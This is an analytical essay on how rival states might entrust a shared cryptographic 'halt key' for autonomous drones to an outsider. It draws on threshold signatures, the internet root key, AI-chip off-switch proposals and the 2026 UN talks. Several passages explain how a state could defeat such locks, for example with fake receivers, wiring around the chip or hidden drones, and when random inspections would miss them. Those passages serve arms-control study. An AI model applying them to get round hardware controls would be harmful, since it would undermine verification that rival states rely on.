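Inspectors might miss a rigged part, so Chaum suggested that each group supply some of the parts. Suppose A's random-number generator produces 0110 and B's produces 1010. The vault adds them digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 and 1 make 0, and gets 1100. Even if B rigged its generator and knew its own digits in advance, it could not predict the result without knowing A's digits.

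Each state could also supply a processor. Both processors would calculate every message, and either could stop a message from leaving the vault if its own result differed. Chaum noted that a group could disable the whole vault with a malicious part. If the vault issued stop codes, B's processor could block one while B was invading. If it issued permissions, blocking them would halt both fleets, which is safer but would let either side force a halt whenever it wanted.

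If a vault broke or erased itself, trustees could restore its contents in a new one from an encrypted copy. Chaum wanted any majority of the trustees to be able to do this, but his method required a separately encrypted copy of a key for every possible majority. For 24 trustees that came to 2,496,144 copies, which he thought would fit on a magnetic tape. *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts that Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented threshold schemes in the same year. These schemes need only one share per trustee.

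Chaum also wanted a public waiting period of at least a day before trustees could restore a vault, so that anyone who suspected a trick could object. A and B could not wait that long for a halt, but they could apply the same rule to replacing the key or changing its holders.

### The key at the top of the internet

When a computer looks up the address of a bank's website, a chain of digital signatures can show that the answer is genuine. The root key is at the top of this chain. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, looks after the key through its affiliate IANA. According to IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8*, activating the hardware that holds the key requires three of seven "Crypto Officers". The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, IANA or Verisign, an American company that helps run the system.

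Two sites in the United States hold the hardware, and each has its own seven officers. Past representatives listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* came from countries including Brazil, Nepal, Canada and the United States. ICANN's *Inside the Room* describes how the officers and ICANN staff hold signing ceremonies, typically four times a year. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer brings a key that opens a safe-deposit box containing credentials needed for signing, watches the ceremony, and tells the wider internet community whether it was conducted properly. The officers do not carry pieces of the root key itself.

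The root key has been a success so far. In 2026 IANA reported the sixteenth audit in a row with no exceptions. But the ceremonies run on a schedule that would be too slow for A and B, who need three holders to answer in seconds. Each holder would have to staff an office day and night, with its share of the key already loaded in a machine. The hardware for the root key is also all in the United States, and a rival of that country would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement for a weapon.

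Replacing the root key takes much longer than using it. ICANN first published the current key on 11 January 2025, and software was supposed to begin trusting it 30 days later, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The key began signing on 11 October 2026, 21 months after publication. The only earlier change was in 2018. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain-name registry, says the switch went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

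Before the switch, more than 95 percent of the address-lookup systems that reported their status had recognised the new key, according to ICANN. An army could update 300 drones much faster than millions of computers across the internet can be updated, but it might still miss some. If 5 percent of A's drones missed a key change, 15 of them would reject a genuine stop code as a forgery and keep attacking. Under a renewable permission, the same 15 would reject every renewal and stop.

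### How many holders must agree

Suppose the five holders can use the key to send a stop code. Each is reachable 95 percent of the time and has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to send a false stop. Assume for now that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

If three of the five must act, the code works whenever at least three are reachable. There are ten ways to choose which three are reachable, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05², or 2.1 percent. The chance of exactly four is 20.4 percent and of all five 77.4 percent, for a total of 99.9 percent. By the same method, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.1 percent.

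| Holders needed | A genuine stop gets through | Corrupt holders can send a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Almost always | 23 percent |
| Three of five | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| All five | 77 percent | About 1 in 3 million |

Three of five looks best by a wide margin. The figures slightly overstate reliability, because a corrupt holder might also refuse to send a genuine stop. In that case, each holder would send one only about 90 percent of the time (0.95 reachable × 0.95 honest), and a genuine stop would get through 99.2 percent of the time.

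A renewable permission makes a 0.1 percent failure rate a serious problem, because the holders have to act to keep the drones armed, and renewing every ten minutes means 144 renewals a day. If renewals failed independently of one another, both fleets would stop by accident about once every six days. The holders could instead renew every minute, with each renewal lasting ten minutes, so that a brief fault would do no harm. An outage longer than ten minutes would still stop the fleets.

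The rule can also be more complicated than a simple count. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of a British weapon that any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm if the prime minister were assassinated. A and B could similarly require at least one of each side's nominees to approve a halt. Either side's nominees could then block a halt by staying silent, much as Poland and Czechoslovakia could block inspections in Korea.

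The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If a mistake gets past one checker one time in ten, five independent checkers should let only one in 100,000 through. The US Air Force reasoned this way, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, until a bomber mistakenly carried six missiles with live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Several people should have noticed, but they skipped or rushed their checks and relied on one another. The holders of a halt key might do the same. With seconds to decide, a third holder could easily sign because two others already had.

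A single event can also affect every holder. The COVID-19 pandemic forced the root key's officers to attend ceremonies remotely. Five governments might buy their signing machines from the same company, depend on the same satellite, or face threats from the same great power. A 1 percent chance of an event that cut off all five would raise the failure rate of a three-of-five stop code from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Adding more holders would hardly lower that rate.

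### Off-switches for AI chips

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let a group of states control an off-switch for AI chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a chip might need a licence from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one licence is enough, the governments can switch a chip off only if they all refuse to issue one. Any single government can switch off everybody's chips by refusing if all of them must issue a licence.

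Aarne and Petrie point out that a state which had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign renewals, shutting down its rivals' chips while its own kept running. They suggest letting a smaller number of states extend the existing rules when negotiations fail. But if too few signatures are required, one state could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

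*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes expiring licences in a proposed worldwide "pause button" for training powerful AI systems, but acknowledges that neither the technology nor the political will for it can be taken for granted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches.

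All of these are still designs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds no prototype of a system in which several parties must sign before an AI training run can start, and classifies the idea as speculative. Nobody has settled what should happen if one of the parties does not respond. Off-switches built into chips are further along but still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put them into enough chips. He thinks many states would reject remote shutdown because of the power it would give whoever controlled it.

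Drones would probably need a stricter system than data centres. Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded group without a state's resources from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Unlocking even a few dozen drones could win a border clash, whereas that many chips would make little difference to a large AI project. The drones' owners would also be states, and Petrie treats defending against a state as a more ambitious goal.

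### Confirming the halt and restarting

After a halt, each receiver could send a signed message giving its serial number and the time it stopped. Suppose the holders hear from 280 of A's 300 drones. The other 20 might have crashed or lost their radios, or they might be preparing to attack. If the halt relied on a stop code, the holders would not know which. Under a renewable permission, none of the 20 could keep operating after their permission expired, provided that their receivers were intact.

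Aarne and Petrie suggest using licences this way for AI chips that a government says have gone missing. If the authority can prove it has issued no new licences for them, other states can be more confident that the chips are not in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that proving a licence was never issued is harder than proving that one was.

If restarting the fleets required approval from three holders, any three could keep both fleets grounded and demand concessions, and the state with fewer soldiers and tanks would suffer more. A and B could make the halt end automatically after 24 hours unless both asked for longer. That would limit the holders' power but would also fix the hour at which fighting could resume. The holders would also need secure backups of their keys. Petrie points out that destroying every copy of a licensing key would permanently disable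 the chips. Under a renewable permission, losing every copy of the keys would likewise ground the fleets permanently unless each state kept an override like Frankel's disable code, but such an override would defeat the purpose of the halt key.

### Drones without receivers

A halt key controls only weapons that have a working receiver. American nuclear weapons carry code locks meant to defeat even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, and early versions put the lock deep inside the bomb's plutonium core. But the owner of those weapons wants the locks to work, whereas A would be trying to get around locks on drones it had built itself, and it could build more drones without them.

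Petrie's approach spreads a lock through the chip, so that cutting it out would ruin the chip. A could still replace the whole chip or run a wire around it to the trigger. Aarne and Petrie regard it as an open question how rivals could confirm that a chip was properly built into a weapon without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. Inspecting the software would not help much, since nobody can reliably verify that it has no hidden mode.

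Random checks would catch some cheating among declared weapons. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one finished device in 1,000. If a state slipped in 1,000 rigged chips, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. With only 30 rigged chips, the chance would be about 3 percent, so drone inspectors would have to open a much larger share. If 30 of A's 300 drones had fake receivers and inspectors opened 20 at random, they would have about an 89 percent chance of finding one. A would hesitate to allow this because B would learn a lot about A's drones.

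The inspectors could not sample drones they did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding undeclared sites the first part of an AI agreement to fail as the forbidden activity gets smaller. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced AI chips, partly because its cooling equipment is recognisable. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and a barn holding thirty drones would need no unusual cooling or power.

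New drones would also be harder to track than new AI chips. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Even so, researchers have traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many drones can fly on cheaper chips from many more suppliers.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals are supposed to, more than it needs to be tamper-proof. That may be right for AI training, which can take months. But in a drone battle, B might not discover that A's receivers were fake until A's drones kept firing after B's had stopped.

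### Stopping both fleets at once

Even if every drone has an honest receiver, one side might stop before the other. If the holders broadcast a stop code that reaches all of A's drones but only half of B's, B's other 150 could keep shooting at targets that no longer shoot back. The holders could tell both fleets to stop at exactly 09:15:00 and wait for confirmation first, but then each side would want to know that the other had received the confirmation, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain.

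A renewable permission largely avoids the problem, because nothing has to arrive for the fleets to stop. The holders would sign a single permission for both fleets, valid until 09:15:00, and then sign no more. Each of A's drones would need a clock that A could not tamper with, since A could otherwise slow the clocks and gain a few extra minutes. B could also jam a renewal on its way to A's drones while letting it through to its own.

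A corrupt group of holders might also sign a secret second permission for one side. For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve conflicting updates. This would make secret permissions harder to issue, as long as nobody had an extra copy of the key. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

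Another remedy is to stop in stages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that rivals could take turns placing part of their chips under a binding commitment, so that neither has to commit all its chips first. A could ground 30 drones, then B 30, and so on for ten rounds. Neither side would be more than 30 drones behind, so each would gain much less by cheating. But if each grounding took 30 seconds to confirm, all twenty would take ten minutes, and the drones still in the air could keep fighting. Taking turns would work better for standing down after a crisis, or for restarting, than for stopping a battle.

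A binding halt also increases the reward for cheating. Aarne and Petrie compare promises that states can drop at any time with rules that the chips themselves enforce. The others can respond immediately if one state breaks a promise, but if a state secretly escapes an enforced rule, the others remain bound while it pulls ahead. Aarne and Petrie considered it implausible that anyone could gain a decisive lead in AI within hours, but a fleet of drones could do great damage to a halted opponent in minutes.

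The risk to A and B would depend on what other weapons they had. If A's drones were halted but its soldiers still had artillery and air defences that the key could not halt, B's 30 hidden drones might destroy many of A's drones without winning the war. A halt key would therefore be least dangerous to accept while autonomous weapons were still a small part of both armies.

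## Who could hold the key, judged by the cases

Rivals have rarely given an outsider much power over their weapons, and they have usually kept some way of getting them back.

| Case | What the outsider held | Who chose it | Could it act alone? | Could the owner take the thing back? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, arms inspection | A right to count arriving weapons | Each side named two states | No, the two pairs could block each other | The armies never gave anything up | The UN Command ended inspections in 1956 |
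| Korea, prisoners | About 23,000 prisoners | Both sides agreed on India | Yes, India had the deciding vote and the guards | No | India returned most of them to their captors |
| Iran, nuclear monitoring | Seals and cameras | Iran accepted the IAEA by treaty | It could report but not intervene | Yes | No check of the most enriched uranium since June 2025 |
| Iran, uranium shipment of 2015 | More than 11,000 kg of uranium | Iran and six powers | Yes, Russia became the owner | No | Russia kept it |
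| Croatia, weapons stores | One of two locks | Both sides accepted the UN | No | Only by breaking in | Serb forces broke in |
| Sarajevo, gun sites | Several hundred heavy weapons | The UN and NATO, under threat of bombing | It could guard them but hardly defend them | Only by force | Serb forces took the sites and hostages |
| Bosnia, air strikes | A veto | The UN and NATO | It could block a strike but not order one | The aircraft stayed with NATO | A general took over the UN's key |
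| Iraq, UN inspections | Access to sites and foreign intelligence | The Security Council | Yes, if Iraq opened the door | Iraq could end access | The inspectors left in 1998 |
| Northern Ireland | A secret record of destroyed weapons | Britain and Ireland | It could certify but not search | Until they were destroyed | The IRA disarmed in 2005 |
| Nepal | Cameras and a register of weapons | The government and the Maoists | It could only report | Yes, the owners had the keys | The army took over the Maoist weapons in 2012 |
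| Crypto AG | The design of cipher machines | Each customer | Yes, in secret | Customers could stop buying | The CIA left in 2018 |
| Starlink | Satellite links | Ukraine asked for the service | Yes | Only by finding another network | SpaceX and Ukraine decide who has access |
| Internet root key | Access to the signing equipment | ICANN | No, it takes three officers and ICANN's staff | ICANN keeps the equipment | Still working |

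Hardly any of these outsiders had both real power and the consent of two rivals. India came closest, with a task that threatened neither army. SpaceX has power without the consent of both sides. Where both sides had a say in the terms, they mostly settled for an outsider who could only watch and report.

The owner's aims explain more of the outcomes than the choice of third party does. The UN supervised stored weapons in Croatia, around Sarajevo and in Nepal, and only the Maoists in Nepal left theirs alone. They wanted to win an election, while the Serbs were fighting for territory. A badly chosen third party can still ruin an arrangement, as happened in Korea, where the commission was evenly split.

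A dozen or so well-documented cases cannot prove much. The table would not include a custodian who succeeded in secret or a deal that two rivals considered and dropped.

### Inspection that reveals too much

States leave outsiders so little power because inspections that expose cheating can also expose a state to attack, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). An inspector who can confirm that a base has no banned missiles can also see how to attack the base. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of cheating, insufficient because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors see everything. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected state safe, and sometimes no level of access provides both.

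Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. Suppose an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, which everyone would notice, and the rival's spies have a 20 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. Cheating is then exposed 28 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If the agreement can offer a reward worth 100 for honesty, a state that cheats loses 28 on average, ignoring any discount for future rewards. If cheating is worth 50, the state will cheat. Inspectors who notice 80 percent of failed attempts would raise the expected loss to 82, which is enough to deter it. But if the inspectors' reports also show the rival how to win a war, the rival may abandon the agreement and use that information.

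Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which their spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by its own means.

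The theory fits Iraq better than Korea. Iraq had good reason to think that the United States would use inspections against Saddam Hussein. In Korea, the northern side may have feared spies too, but it was also bringing in aircraft that the armistice did not allow. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that the design of inspections matters only once two rivals are open to a deal, and that today's rivals probably are not.

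States A and B would face a severe form of the trade-off, because spies cannot check a halt receiver inside a drone the way they can count battleships in a harbour. Drones also share parts and factories with other products, so an inspector would learn about much more than the receivers.

### Outsiders as vaults

An outsider could ease the problem by inspecting A's drones and telling B only whether they complied. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that some international bodies already work as "a kind of bank vault". Scholars have mostly valued such bodies for spreading information, but a state that discovers a violation may keep quiet if publishing the evidence would reveal how the state obtained it.

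In 1962 the United States published its intelligence on the Soviet missiles in Cuba and gained a great deal of support. The next year, a damage assessment circulated by the director of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but withheld them. Instead of publishing or withholding such evidence, a government could give it to a body that can study it without passing it on.

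Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested this in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, using data on intelligence given to the IAEA. After the Agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from better secrecy, since the Cold War ended and inspections became stricter in the same period.

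The finding also covers only part of what A and B would need. Governments that gave the IAEA intelligence were informing on other states, whereas A would be revealing its own weaknesses to a body that might employ B's citizens. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that governments choose what to disclose and so gain quiet influence over the body that depends on them. A major power could gain similar influence over a custodian that relied on its satellites.

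### The United Nations

The holder of a halt key would need to be quick, discreet, hard to bully and acceptable to both A and B. If the two states agreed that either could demand a short halt without giving a reason, any competent office with the right machines could act quickly enough. Deciding whether to extend the halt would be harder.

The UN Secretary-General is a natural candidate. Almost every state belongs to the UN, its Charter forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from governments, and the Secretary-General can decide alone. The office has held a key before, over NATO's air strikes in Bosnia.

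Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who held that key, lost his job in 1996 when the United States vetoed a second term. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block an appointment, so a Secretary-General who hoped to stay would think carefully before halting one of those members' drones. A and B would also be accepting future Secretaries-General they did not yet know. António Guterres, for example, leaves office at the end of 2026, according to ABC News.

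The Council has more authority than any other candidate on the list because its decisions can bind every UN member. But if A or B were a permanent member, or had one as a close ally, a single veto could prevent a halt.

The 2015 Iran deal prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would let them return. A halt could work the same way, starting at either side's request and continuing until the Council voted to end it.

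This would protect the halt from a veto, but it would also let one permanent member prolong the halt. If A used the halt to move its tanks forward, A's ally could veto every attempt to release B's drones. Members might also dispute whether a decision was valid, as Russia and China did when they refused to recognise the sanctions on Iran that Britain, France and Germany restored in 2025. A drone's receiver would still accept a valid signature during such a dispute, but the keyholders might not agree on what the Council had decided.

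### A technical agency

A new agency modelled on the IAEA could inspect receivers, run the signing machines day and night, and build a staff who understood drones, none of which the Secretary-General's office can do. No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board, and most states accept its inspectors, as even Iran still does in principle. Carnegie and Carson's evidence suggests that an agency can become better at keeping secrets.

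But the IAEA only inspects and reports, and its Board debates before it votes. A and B would have to let the new agency's duty officer act before any government had discussed the matter. Neither the IAEA nor its Board has that power over any country's weapons. A and B could limit the officer's power by writing strict rules in advance, but the rules might not fit the crisis.

An agency with such a key would attract spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty body in The Hague, from a car parked nearby. An agency holding a signing key could keep it offline, but its staff would still be open to pressure from their home governments and through their families and careers. Large contributors could also threaten to withhold funding.

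An agency therefore looks better suited to checking and operating the system than to deciding when both fleets should stop. Checking and operating it is still a large part of the work, and none of the other candidates could do it without help.

### A neutral state

A state can protect a vault with its own police and army, outlaw misuse of the key, and give one minister the decision. Its reputation would suffer if it cheated. The difficulty is finding a state that both rivals still regard as neutral.

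Switzerland was long the obvious choice of custodian. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss government adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. It argued that neutrality forbids military help to either side but allows sanctions. Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries. That summer, the Russian foreign ministry rejected Switzerland's offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status.

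Western politicians complained as well. Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns because of its neutrality, and many of them saw the refusal as helping the aggressor.

Russia still accepts Switzerland in some diplomatic roles. Switzerland continued to represent Russian interests in Georgia, as it had since 2009. Russia also joined the consensus that let Switzerland chair the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in 2026, and Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Geneva that February. Russia seems willing to let Switzerland host talks or pass messages when that suits it, but this takes much less trust than letting Switzerland hold a key.

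The other traditional neutrals are no easier for Russia to accept. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, while Austria and Ireland apply the EU's sanctions.

Most of the successful go-betweens of 2025 and 2026 have been states that never claimed the Swiss kind of neutrality:

- Oman carried messages between the United States and Iran in the spring of 2025 and again in February 2026.
- Qatar and Egypt worked with the United States on the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025.
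- Saudi Arabia hosted American and Russian officials in February 2025, and Turkey hosted Russian and Ukrainian delegations in Istanbul that summer.
- The United Arab Emirates arranged many of the prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, and hosted talks between them and the United States in January 2026.

Turkey belongs to NATO and Qatar hosts a large American air base. Both sides accepted them anyway, apparently because each had dealings with them and thought they could deliver messages to the other. A and B might find such a state more easily than one with no stake in their quarrel.

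But a mediator can be useful without being trusted very far. If Oman had favoured one side, the other could have gone to Qatar for the next round. A key holder needs more trust, because a side whose fleet is stopped at the wrong moment may not get the chance to choose a different one.

Go-betweens are also exposed to attack and economic pressure. Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar in June 2025, and in September Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha, the Qatari capital. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods in a trade dispute, and the Swiss government spent months negotiating it down. A great power could also use tariffs to press for a halt or to prevent one.

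### The Red Cross and its digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a better claim to neutrality than most governments. It works on both sides of wars, visits prisoners, and in October 2025 carried hostages out of Gaza with the agreement of Israel and Hamas. It also keeps secrets unusually well. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that international law entitled the ICRC to withhold information about its work, even in court.

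Since 2020 the ICRC and several universities have been developing a signal that machines would have to trust. It is a digital emblem, a version of the red cross that hospitals and relief organisations could attach to their computers. A cross painted on a roof doesn't identify those computers to a hacker, or to a program that spreads through a network by itself.

In a design from researchers at ETH Zurich, the hospital signs a short message, which serves as an emblem, stating that its server is protected. A trusted authority, such as a government, signs the hospital's key, and the ICRC could do this too. An attacking program can check both signatures and leave the server alone. The design lets the program look for the emblem without revealing that it is preparing an attack, because few attackers would look if doing so exposed them.

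In October 2024 the international conference of Red Cross societies and governments encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on a digital emblem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the work in 2025. Hospitals do not yet use the digital emblem as a recognised protection in war.

If the ICRC signed a hospital's key, it would be vouching for a fact that it could check without time pressure and that would probably stay true for years. The attacker would still decide whether to attack, and would have a legal duty to spare the hospital even if it displayed no emblem. A halt key takes that decision away from the attacker. Its holder would have to judge uncertain evidence within seconds, knowing that a halt would usually favour one side.

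Theft of a halt key would also do more damage than theft of an emblem key. A thief could use an emblem key to disguise a military server as a hospital until others stopped trusting the key, but could use a halt key to leave a fleet defenceless. Hackers have already broken into the ICRC's systems, in an attack discovered in January 2022 that reached the personal data of more than 515,000 people.

Holding the key could also damage the ICRC's other work. It has offices in more than 90 countries and needs armies' consent to reach prisoners and civilians. If B lost a battle because of a halt, it could expel the ICRC's staff. A renewable permission would be worse, because the ICRC would have to sign every authorisation that kept the drones attacking.

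The ICRC would be doing this while campaigning for limits on the same weapons. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged governments to start negotiating new rules that November. In *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), the organisation's head told the Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The ICRC might reasonably vouch that a holder's public key was genuine, or that a halted drone was carrying wounded people, but it seems unlikely to agree to do more.

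### A company

A company could probably have a halt system running sooner than any treaty body. Large technology firms already operate signing services around the clock, and A and B could write penalties into the contract and change suppliers if the service was poor. Unlike the Security Council, a company has no members who can veto a decision.

A private firm has a home government, and this matters even when the firm is designed to serve everyone. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, is a Belgian cooperative owned by member banks from many countries, and it describes itself as neutral. After the attacks of September 2001, it secretly gave data to the US Treasury in response to American subpoenas, as newspapers revealed in 2006. It cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022 because EU law required it to.

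SWIFT may have had no lawful alternative, which is why a rival would find it hard to rely on such a company. Even an owner better behaved than Crypto AG's, or less impulsive than Elon Musk, would have to obey a court order. A and B could divide the work among companies in several countries, but someone would have to choose the companies and settle disputes between them. Companies are more promising as suppliers of equipment that both sides can take apart.

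### A panel that includes both rivals

A and B could also sit on the body that holds the key. Each would see every request, hear the evidence and know how the other had voted. Neither would have to trust anyone to be perfectly neutral, because its own officer would be in the room.

In July 2022, Russia and Ukraine signed separate but matching agreements with Turkey and the UN to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Officials from all four parties worked at a centre in Istanbul, and joint teams inspected the ships so that Russia could check they carried no weapons. Almost 33 million tonnes of food left Ukraine in a year. This is probably the best recent evidence that two states at war can run a shared control system with outsiders.

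It also shows how easily one member can stop such a system. Russia suspended its participation for a few days in October 2022 after an attack on its fleet, and Ukraine accused it of slowing the inspections. In July 2023 Russia refused to renew the agreement. The drones on A and B's border could not wait a week for officials to settle a dispute, as grain outside a port can.

The voting rule would therefore matter more than the number of seats. If both rivals had to approve a halt, either could block it. If a halt could pass without their votes, their seats would give them information but little protection.

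As a compromise, either rival could still demand a short halt by itself, but three outside members would decide by majority whether to extend it or end it early. A threshold scheme would prevent any single outsider from using the key. A and B might each choose one outsider and have to agree on the third, who would often have the deciding vote, as India did on the prisoners' commission.

The third outsider would then attract most of the pressure. A and B could keep a list of acceptable people from different countries and draw one by lot each month, so nobody would know far ahead whom to threaten. This would not help if every country on the list depended on the same great power. The rivals' officers would also learn something about each other's fleets from every request, so the panel should see only what it needs for a decision, and a technical agency should keep the inspection records.

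Of the six candidates, a panel like this requires A and B to place the least trust in any one outsider. It would be more complicated to set up than a single holder, and slower when a halt required judgement. It would help neither state much if the other refused to fit receivers that work as agreed.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

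In early September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work by adopting a report that described what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had first weakened the text, for example by removing references to how predictable and traceable the weapons should be. By the time of its adoption, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules.

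The review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed doing so, and a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the proposal. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but his account of the changing text is detailed.

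The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she accepted that others might view it less favourably.

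The majority could also pursue a treaty through a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing, explains that the UN must convene one if 65 parties agree to a written proposal. Seventy parties already supported negotiations in September. However, Russia and the United States could stay away from the conference, and a treaty they had not joined would not restrict their drones.

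No state appears to have proposed giving an outsider control over autonomous weapons. The nearest provision, in a draft of the experts' text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states ensure that they could deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or that the weapon could destroy or disable itself. Either mechanism would belong to the weapon's owner, like the switch Sherman Frankel wanted for nuclear missiles. The draft put each weapon under a responsible chain of command and had no provision for a foreign official who could interrupt it.

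Several governments oppose even much weaker measures than that. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records Russia's position that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. Turkey, which has hosted talks between Russia and Ukraine, said the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to another United Nations transcript.
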